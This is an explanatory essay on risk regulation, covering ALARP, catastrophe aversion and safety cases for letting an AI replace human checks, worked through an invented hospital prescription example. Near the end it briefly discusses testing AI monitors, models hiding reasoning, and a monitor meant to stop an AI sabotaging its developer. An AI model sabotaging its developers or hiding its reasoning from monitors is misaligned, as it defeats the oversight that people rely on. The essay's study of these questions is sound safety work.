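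Below the upper limit, a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major chemical hazards, says this judgement should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of a taskforce appointed by the Prime Minister, says nuclear companies near the upper limit can refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit, while those at the lower boundary can refuse it once the cost exceeds the benefit.

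The taskforce argues that ALARP now forces the nuclear industry to keep reducing risks even where further reductions are nearly worthless. For example, the target for radiation exposure outside a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which is HSE's one-in-a-million yearly risk of death divided by an assumed 5% risk of death per sievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. Inspectors were meant to stop asking for improvements once a site met the target, but they and the companies came to treat it as a requirement. In one reactor design, extra air filters reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

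The legal test is also unclear. Courts have sometimes required gross disproportion, but the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The taskforce recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test, and asked ministers, not regulators, to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026).

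Progress since then has been slow. The think tank Centre for British Progress found that only 10 of the 47 had made significant headway and that some promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, end of September 2026). The Treasury expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). For industry in general, HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but wrote in June 2025 that it didn't intend to change the principles behind its three bands.

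### The case for minimising expected loss

If every life counts equally, each of 50 people killed in a disaster loses as much as someone who dies alone, so the disaster is exactly 50 times as bad as an accident that kills one. A regulator who accepts this should minimise expected deaths, with no special limit for disasters.

A special limit can also increase total deaths by diverting money from measures that would save more lives. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 2,500 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, and HSE's limit forces its owner to halve that chance at a cost of £1 million a year. This prevents 0.01 deaths a year on average, so each life saved costs £100 million. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes. At that price, the same money spent on roads would save 100 times as many lives.

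The comparison is fair only if someone would otherwise spend the money on roads. HSE points out that when it considers a safety investment by a railway operator, it can't ask whether the health service could use the money better. If the plant's owners would otherwise have paid themselves a dividend, the limit may well save lives, though very expensively.

Safety rules can do more direct harm when they delay something that would prevent deaths. The nuclear taskforce notes that burning gas for electricity harms people's health and that one large reactor could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Nuclear regulators can't take these effects into account in individual decisions. The same argument applies to AI checks that replace a worse check or no check at all. In Utah, for example, officials argued that patients would be in danger if they couldn't renew their prescriptions.

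Extra weight for disasters also conflicts with another idea of fairness, as Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk*. Two people are enough to explain the conflict. Let their independent risks of death be $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the badness of one death and of two. The expected badness is

$$(p_1+p_2)\,b_1+p_1p_2\,(b_2-2b_1).$$

Suppose the total risk $p_1+p_2$ is fixed and we want to share it equally. Equal sharing maximizes the product $p_1p_2$, so it reduces the expected badness only if $b_2<2b_1$, meaning that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Someone averse to catastrophes believes that two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one.

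If two people face a total risk of 1, for example, we can give one person all the risk, and exactly one person dies. Or we can give each person a 50% risk, which is fairer but creates a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. A regulator can't consistently prefer equal risks for their fairness and also regard the double death as especially bad, at least if the number of deaths is all that counts. Minimising expected deaths avoids the contradiction only by ignoring how the risk is shared.

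### The case for extra weight on disasters

Many people seem to be averse to catastrophes. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a reply to Keeney, asked people to compare two risks to a group of $N$ people. In the first, one person was certain to die, but nobody knew who. In the second, each person had an independent $1/N$ chance of dying. The expected toll is one death in both cases. Most respondents preferred the certain death to the chance of several, which the test counted as aversion to catastrophe.

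This only weakly supports special limits on disasters. When $N$ is large, the independent risks produce no deaths 37% of the time and five or more only about 0.4% of the time, so we can learn little from the choice about accidents that kill 50. The choice was also hypothetical, and people might think differently about a loss they had to pay to prevent.

Public reactions to accidents often depend on more than the number of deaths, so a regulator who set limits by death toll alone would miss much of what the public objects to. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activity providers, although such deaths were historically rare and the government normally reserved licensing for activities such as storing explosives. HSE attributes the decision to a belief that organisations looking after young people owe them an especially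 high standard of care. Similarly, deaths from faulty gas heaters cause more concern when a landlord has avoided a cheap safety check.

HSE sets a limit for only one size of accident, which leaves open whether large disasters deserve extra weight. The limit is 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A limit of 500 deaths once in 50,000 years would have the same average, so it would give every death equal weight. Lowering that to once in 500,000 years would give more weight to deaths in larger disasters. HSE refers readers elsewhere for methods of extending its limit to other sizes of accident.

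A better reason to give severe losses extra weight is that some are irreversible. A company can recover from a bad year, and investigators can learn from a crash, but a bankrupt company can't use later savings to make up for its loss. HSE requires stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly when harm would be permanent or would affect future generations. In principle, a calculation of expected loss should include these consequences, but in practice it usually includes the bill for the accident and leaves out the activities that the accident would end.

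Uncertain probabilities create a further problem, because the average may depend almost entirely on the worst cases. Suppose a severe error in the opening example costs at least 10 million, and that the probability of a cost above $x$ million is

$$P(S>x)=\left(\frac{10}{x}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad E[S]=\frac{10\,\alpha}{\alpha-1}\quad(\alpha>1).$$

With $\alpha=1.25$, the average severe error costs 50 million, as in the original example, and the AI has a much lower expected loss than people. With $\alpha=1.02$, the average is 510 million, and people have the lower expected loss because the average is above the break-even point of 411 million. To tell these cases apart, the organisation would have to know whether 5.6% or 9.5% of severe errors cost more than 100 million. It would never collect enough data, because a severe error gets past the AI only about once in 50 years. If $\alpha$ is 1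 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and the answer depends on the ceiling someone chooses for the possible loss.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that extreme warming is much more likely than a normal distribution would suggest, because we have limited data for estimating how widely warming might vary. In his model, harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero, and it grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. This result is known as the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up almost everything to remove even a slight risk of catastrophe.

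William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes must fall slowly enough, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If society would accept some tiny risk of the worst outcome in return for a finite benefit, the harm has a limit and the expected loss is finite. The infinite expected loss therefore comes partly from a choice about how to value extreme poverty, not from evidence about the climate.

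Nordhaus's reply refutes the result that the expected loss is infinite, but a finite expected loss can still be useless for decisions if it changes tenfold with a small change in $\alpha$. A limit on probability has a practical advantage for such risks because a regulator can apply it without knowing the size of the largest loss. The case for minimising expected loss is much stronger when losses have a known ceiling, as with the interval cancers that a screening programme could miss in a year.

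### Applying the rules to the opening example

In the opening example, an organisation has a 10% chance each year of making a severe error that costs 50 million. People check everything for 5 million a year and miss 2% of severe errors, while an AI costs 0.1 million a year and misses 20%. Having the AI check everything and people also check the riskiest tenth of cases, for an extra 0.5 million, could work better than either alone.

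The result depends on triage, meaning how well the organisation picks out the risky cases. If people see a share $t$ of the severe errors, the yearly chance of a severe miss is

$$10\%\times\big[\,0.20\,(1-t)+0.02\,t\,\big].$$

This pessimistically assumes that the AI never catches a severe error that people missed. With $t=90\%$, the yearly chance of a severe miss is 0.38%. Undetected ordinary errors cost 0.5 million, the same as with the AI alone. The checks cost 0.6 million and severe misses add 0.19 million on average, for a total of 1.29 million.

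| | People alone | AI alone | AI, plus people on the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (millions) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 1.29 |
| Yearly chance of a severe miss | 0.2% | 2% | 0.38% |
| 97.5% expected shortfall (millions) | 12.0 | 40.6 | 8.7 |
| 99% expected shortfall (millions) | 18.0 | 50.6 | 20.1 |

The mixed design has the lowest expected loss and the lowest expected shortfall at the level bank regulators use. At the 99% level, people alone have a slightly lower expected shortfall, because the average covers fewer outcomes and a severe miss makes up more of it. The mixed design's shortfall at that level is about 2 million higher, but its average loss is nearly 7 million a year lower.

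ALARP also favours the mixed design over the AI alone. Adding people for the riskiest tenth costs 0.5 million and prevents severe losses worth 0.81 million a year. Having people check the other nine tenths as well would cost another 4.5 million, 50 times the 0.09 million in severe losses it would prevent. If people and the AI made independent mistakes, these extra checks would also prevent many ordinary errors, but they would still cost about ten times as much as they saved.

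The limits for fatal accidents are far stricter. If the severe error killed 50 people instead of costing 50 million, the yearly risk would be 10 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 with people alone, 19 times with the mixed design and 100 times with the AI alone. To meet the limit with the mixed design, the organisation would have to make severe errors only once in 190 years instead of once in ten. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour is about 0.0009% a year for a system that runs continuously, and the risk with people alone would be more than 200 times that. None of the three checks would meet either limit, so the organisation would have to prevent the errors or add further independent protection.

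A regulator of the original, financial risk might instead cap the chance of a severe miss at 0.5% a year. The AI alone would exceed the cap. The mixed design would meet it if triage sent at least 83% of severe errors to people, but at 80% the yearly chance would be 0.56%. If the regulator then required people to do all the checks, the organisation would spend another 6.9 million a year on checks and ordinary errors to reduce that chance by 0.36 percentage points. That is 1.9 billion for each severe loss prevented, although each loss costs only 50 million. Sending people a few more of the risky cases would probably meet the cap much more cheaply, so a regulator should cap the risk and let the organisation choose the method.

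These figures also assume that triage and the AI check make unrelated mistakes. If the same model does both, it may misclassify a severe error as harmless in triage and then miss it again in the check, so no person sees it. In the worst case, the check misses all of the 10% of severe errors that triage fails to select. The yearly chance of a severe miss then rises from 0.38% to 1.18%, and the expected loss rises to 1.69 million, slightly more than with the AI alone. Triage would have to select 97% of severe errors to meet the 0.5% cap. Simple rules that don't depend on the model's output, such as sending every case above a certain value to a person, would reduce these shared mistakes.

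If 90% of severe errors are selected for review and the original assumption about triage holds, the organisation can meet the cap only if reviewers also miss no more than 3.3% of the selected errors. Searchers in laboratory experiments miss 30–40% of rare targets, and a severe error would turn up only about once in 11 years even among the riskiest tenth of cases. The organisation would therefore have to plant severe errors among those cases so that reviewers see them more often.

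## What a safety case for replacing a human check must show

A regulator has no reason to assume that an organisation's triage and reviewers are good enough to meet a cap. In many industries, the organisation would have to justify such claims in a safety case. A British defence standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

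*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal, on the theory that companies know their own technology best and that detailed rules go out of date.

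### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the AI misses no more than 5% of lethal prescribing errors". The evidence might be a test on 1,000 prescriptions. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to show that the test prescriptions resemble real ones, that the graders knew the right answers, and that hospitals will use the same version of the AI as the testers did.

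Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a template by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute for this omission. The template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate. For example, the hospital may start using a drug that wasn't in the test. The author can answer the defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim to drugs in the test, or leave the defeater as a residual risk that a named person accepts. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence.

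### Defining severe failure and measuring people

Suppose 50 hospitals ask a regulator to let an AI take over the pharmacist's check on prescriptions. (The figures here are invented.) The hospitals write 10 million prescriptions a year, and about 200 of them contain a severe error, meaning one that would kill or permanently injure the patient.

The hospitals must first define a severe failure and agree on a limit. In this case, a severe failure is a severe prescription error that the check misses, and the regulator allows at most 10 a year across all 50 hospitals. (A limit of one a year per hospital would allow 50 in total.) To support the definition, the hospitals could have two groups of clinicians separately grade a few hundred past errors and show that the groups mostly agree on which were severe.

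No test can supply the number 10, because it depends on how much harm people will accept. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which AI risks society should accept. It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The most common failure at this step is to set no number. Utah's agreement with Doctronic set no pass mark, and the British government declined to quantify its "competent and careful" driver.

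The safety case must next show how often the human check misses severe errors. Over a year, staff plant 1,000 severe errors among real prescriptions, withdraw any that the pharmacists pass, and find that the pharmacists missed 100, or 10% (95% interval: 8.3% to 12.0%). At that rate, about 20 real severe errors a year get past the pharmacists today. Planting raises the number of severe errors from 200 to 1,200 in 10 million prescriptions, so they stay rare enough for the test to reflect ordinary working conditions. This step most often fails because nobody measures the human miss rate. Neither Utah nor Meta has published how often the people it plans to replace, or has replaced, let a severe problem through.

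### Showing the miss rate on severe cases

A random sample of 100,000 prescriptions would contain only about two severe errors. The hospitals therefore give the AI the same 1,000 planted errors, and it misses 60, or 6% (4.7% to 7.6%). At that rate, there would be 12 severe failures a year instead of 20. The AI's whole interval is below the pharmacists', which would be good evidence that the AI does better on these cases.

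Building severe cases to order gives the hospitals 1,000 tests where a year of ordinary work would give 200, but someone has to choose the mix. Say half of the planted errors were overdoses and half were dangerous combinations of drugs. The AI missed 1% of the overdoses and 11% of the combinations, while the pharmacists missed 10% of each. The real miss rate is

$$m=\sum_k w_k\,m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the miss rate for errors of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is that kind's share of the severe errors that doctors really make. If combinations make up 80% of those, the AI's miss rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9%. It would let through 18 severe errors a year, hardly fewer than the pharmacists do. A case that reports only the 6% hides this, so the hospitals should report each kind separately and take the weights from records of past harm.

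Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant have a weight but no measured miss rate. People or models with the same blind spots as the AI would be especially likely to leave these errors out of the cases they write. Constructed cases can also be too easy or unusually hard, so the measured miss rate may be far from the rate in everyday use. The synthetic transcripts that Anthropic used to test its monitors may have been too easy, and the requests that Ji and colleagues wrote to test Claude Code's auto mode were unusually hard. The best protection is to include every real severe error on record, however few there are, and to report the results for those separately.

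### Shared failures, exposure and the return of the pharmacist

All 50 hospitals would use the same model, so the safety case must show a limit on the harm a shared fault could cause. For example, an update might make the AI miss every error involving one class of drugs. Suppose those errors make up a tenth of the severe ones, or 20 a year. If the hospitals learned of the fault only from injured patients after six months, it would have caused about nine extra severe failures, nearly the whole yearly limit. If they installed each update in five hospitals first and reran the planted errors every day, they could catch the fault before it harmed anyone.

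That works only for the kinds of error that were planted. For the rest, the hospitals might keep pharmacists checking everything at five sites. Those sites would see about two errors of the affected kind a year and stop 90% of them, so the first catch would come after six or seven months on average. By then, about 10 such errors would have got through at the other 45 hospitals, even if a single catch were enough to reveal the fault. Keeping a few human checkers is therefore a slow way to detect a fault when the errors are this rare. Sufficient evidence would be a measured detection time for known kinds of fault, plus an explicit assumption about the largest unknown one. Applicants are more likely to offer a second AI model and assume that its mistakes are independent of the first's, which most tests of AI models contradict.

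The limit of 10 is a yearly total, so meeting it depends on the number of severe errors doctors make as well as the AI's miss rate. With a 6% miss rate, the hospitals could have at most 167 severe errors a year, which at the present error rate means 8.3 million prescriptions. They already write 10 million, which would put them over the limit. Doctors who trust the AI to catch their mistakes may also make more of them. If severe errors rose by half, the effect would be the same as 50% more prescriptions. The approval should therefore set a ceiling for both prescriptions and severe errors, and require monthly counts of each. Applicants usually make the mistake of stating only a rate per decision, which can stay constant while the yearly total doubles.

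Lastly, the case must state when the pharmacists would return. The hospitals could plant 100 severe errors a month and restore the human check if the AI misses 12 or more. If the AI's miss rate stayed at its normal 6%, this would happen by chance about once in five years. If the rate jumped to 15%, there would be an 84% chance of reaching 12 misses within a month, but if it rose to 9%, that would take about five months. The evidence includes this calculation, a rehearsal, and a list of pharmacists who could start work the following week. As on American railways, the usual mistake is to watch a measure that can stay good while severe misses increase.

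The pharmacists should also return whenever the model is updated, and stay until the hospitals have repeated the tests. This requires the hospitals to know that the model has changed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and that users know the setting but may never learn of the weaknesses. The behaviour of agentic systems can also drift as interactions accumulate. The approval would have to require the developer to report changes and known failures, because the hospitals may not otherwise know about them.

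### Three standards of acceptance

Whether 12 severe failures a year is acceptable depends on the standard. The regulator could require that the AI be at least as safe as the present system, that its risk stay below a fixed limit, or that its risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Researchers have used versions of these standards in AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several types of argument, including comparative arguments and arguments from formal risk assessment.

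Applying ALARP requires costs. Having pharmacists check everything costs £20 million a year, and the AI costs £0.5 million. For another £2 million, pharmacists could also check the riskiest tenth of prescriptions, which contains 90% of the severe errors. Because people and the AI miss some of the same errors, suppose the pharmacists would catch only half of those the AI had missed there. They would prevent 5.4 severe failures a year and leave 6.6, at a cost of about £370,000 for each one prevented. If preventing a severe failure is worth £2 million, ALARP requires this extra check. Having pharmacists check the other nine tenths as well would cost £18 million and prevent another 0.6 a year, or £30 million for each one prevented. That cost is grossly disproportionate, so ALARP doesn't require it.

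The last row of the table has a different starting point, in which two pharmacists check every prescription, at a cost of £40 million a year, and let through only six severe errors.

| Proposal | At least as safe as now | At most 10 a year | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (12 a year) replaces one pharmacist (20) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| AI with pharmacists on the riskiest tenth (6.6) replaces one pharmacist (20) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
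| AI with pharmacists on the riskiest tenth (6.6) replaces two pharmacists (6) | Fail | Pass | Pass |

If the limit were 15 instead of 10, the AI alone would meet the first two standards but still fail ALARP, because the hospitals would not have taken a cheap and effective precaution.

The comparative standard suits a check that people do badly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk because surgeons fail quite often. But the standard also allows any system that is slightly better than a very bad check. Under this standard, the hospitals in the last row have to spend £37.5 million a year to avoid 0.6 severe failures.

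A fixed limit avoids both problems but can block an improvement. If the regulator rejects using the AI alone because 12 exceeds the limit of 10, and the hospitals can't afford anything better, they keep a system that lets through 20. In that case, the regulator could reasonably approve the AI temporarily and set a date by which the hospitals must meet the limit.

ALARP handles these cases better, provided someone can put a value on the harm. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. It seems unlikely to do so by itself. If the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, so ALARP would require all of them. A regulator would also need to set a limit on the probability, and someone would have to show that the system meets it.

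### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Testing can show whether a system meets the hospitals' limit, because checking a 5% miss rate takes only hundreds of severe cases. No practical amount of testing can do the same for aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

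Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system with the same requirement that gets one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 16 days of testing. Some AI checks seem to fit this description, since dangerous cases are rare and a model can answer in seconds. But 16 days at that speed is about 14 million tests, and each would need a separate dangerous case with a known right answer, drawn in realistic proportions. No hospital has 14 million such cases, so testers would run out of cases long before they ran out of computing time.

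Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system that programmers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving many that each cause failures only rarely. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

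A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so the repaired program has to run for a long time again before anyone can be confident in it. Retraining a model to fix one kind of miss presents the same problem on a larger scale, because it may change the model's answers to unrelated cases. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. In 1993 nobody knew how to use tests from one environment to predict failures in another.

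Strict limits can still be sensible. By their account, one failure in a billion hours means about a one-in-ten chance of a single failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement for one of many critical systems on an aircraft. But a system could meet the limit without anyone being able to prove it by testing.

### Adding what engineers knew before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Statisticians then find the starting assumption consistent with those beliefs that makes the system look worst.

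Take one part of the hospitals' system, the check for tenfold overdoses. The regulator wants its miss rate $X$ to be at most $b$, or 1 in 1,000. Because a simple dose rule that people can inspect backs up the AI, the engineers are 70% confident in advance that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, or 1 in 10,000. They say nothing about the other 30%. After $n$ independent tests without a miss, Bayes' rule gives a confidence in the bound of at least

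$$P(X\le b\mid n)\;\ge\;\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n},$$

where $\theta$ is the 70%. The worst case puts all of that 70% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 30% just above 1 in 1,000, which is as close to acceptable as an unacceptable system can be and therefore the hardest to expose.

With $n$ = 3,000, the numerator is 0.7 × 0.741 = 0.519 and the second term in the denominator is 0.3 × 0.050 = 0.015, so the engineers can be 97% confident. If their prior confidence were 50% instead of 70%, they would reach 94%, and if it were 10%, only 62%. If the 70% applied only to the 1-in-1,000 bound and not to the stricter figure, the worst case would leave it at 70% however many clean tests they ran. For clean tests to raise their confidence in that case, they would also need prior evidence that the system is much better than required.

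Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate a related quantity, the chance that a system will get through its next cases without a failure. With the same 70% and 3,000 clean tests, their formula gives at least a 99.7% chance that the check catches the next 20 tenfold overdoses. The worst starting assumption is different for this question and puts the other 30% of the probability near a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, because a much worse system would probably have failed the tests. Salako and Muhammad stress that an assumption is conservative only for a particular question, so a company can't reuse one "cautious" assumption throughout its case.

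The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and earlier work found that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when successes may come in runs and the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as the system passes more tests. This is because a system that is not quite good enough would also produce long runs of successes if its failures were clustered.

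No version of the method covers a change that the tests didn't include. If 2% of next year's overdoses involve a new drug, 3,000 clean tests on the old drugs put no limit on how many of those the AI will miss. In the worst case it misses them all, and the overall miss rate is 2.1%, 21 times the 0.1% bound. A new version of the model is a bigger problem because, strictly speaking, it has passed no tests. The engineers can carry over some confidence from the earlier version, but they have to justify it by showing what changed.

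For ordinary software, prior confidence can come from analysis of the code. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which prove properties of programs mathematically, to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. That leaves little to justify 70% prior confidence in the model itself. In the example, that confidence came from the dose rule, and simple protections like it may strengthen a safety case more than a further gain in the model's accuracy would.

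### Recent safety cases for AI

Most work on safety cases for the most capable AI models concerns what Habli and colleagues call upstream safety, which is about whether a general-purpose model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, regardless of how it is used. The hospitals need a case for downstream safety, which concerns a system doing one job in one place, such as checking prescriptions. A hospital that buys a product built on a general-purpose model may get an upstream safety case from the developer but will still have to write the downstream one itself. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn in *What's Your Context* that the development of these models can be too complex for established methods, which were designed for a particular context.

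Habli and colleagues' "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) proposal links four arguments. The first covers ethics, including trade-offs between safety and values such as fairness. The second covers the whole system, including its backups, monitoring and human oversight. The third covers a model trained for a specific purpose, and the fourth covers the general-purpose model it is built on. In the hospitals' safety case, only the miss rate is mainly about the model. The limit, the human baseline, exposure and reversion are about how hospitals work, so even excellent test results from a developer could leave most of the case unwritten.

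The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Habli and colleagues quote and endorse the statement in a 2025 report from the institute that safety cases "should make arguments about more than just the technical system".

Feakins and colleagues think most of this work still starts too late. In their reading, AI developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of design decisions engineers made over years, and the tests before release are only one step in the argument. Given what Butler and Finelli showed about testing, this criticism is strongest for the rarest and worst failures, because passing a test is the weakest evidence against them.

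The earlier evidence is harder to specify. *Safety Cases* (2024), one of the papers that Feakins and colleagues criticise, rated sixteen arguments a developer could use. It rated them on how soon they would be practical, how strong they could be, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. One of the highest-rated arguments depended on models reasoning in writing, and the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

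Britain can't yet require any of this from the developers of such models. The Commons committee notes that the institute isn't a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, so it isn't guaranteed access to new models before release. The gaps the committee lists include risk thresholds, evidence of safety before release, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and powers to halt deployment. The committee's chair wrote on 30 November that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the report's principles that day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

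### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A safety case can be thorough on paper and do nothing for safety. The best-known warning is the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how the method can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise. Critics also say there is no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopted safety cases because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that they were useful. They answer that a safety case should be a shared way of thinking about risk throughout a system's life, and that producing the document without that thinking is a misuse. They may be right, but a regulator who receives a 300-page safety case can't easily tell whether that thinking took place.

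Confirmation bias is a more specific worry, because the hospitals choose the tests and want to save £17.5 million a year or more. Suppose the AI misses 6% of severe errors and passes a test if it misses no more than 5%. It would pass a test of 100 severe errors 44% of the time. If the hospitals ran three such tests and submitted the best result, they would have a pass more than 80% of the time, even if every statement in the safety case were true. To prevent this, the regulator could have someone else plant the errors and require the hospitals to register every test before they run it.

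*Safety Cases* proposed that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues against the system. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. The underlying problem remains, but paying outsiders to find defeaters would address it without a second document.

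Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk from the start of development, and that the objection applies only to the version AI developers have adopted. The two sides would probably agree on what the hospitals should do, since both would want the results from the planted errors. They would disagree more about a monitor meant to stop an AI from sabotaging its developer. Nobody has a set of real sabotage cases to test it on, so most of the safety case would have to be argument.
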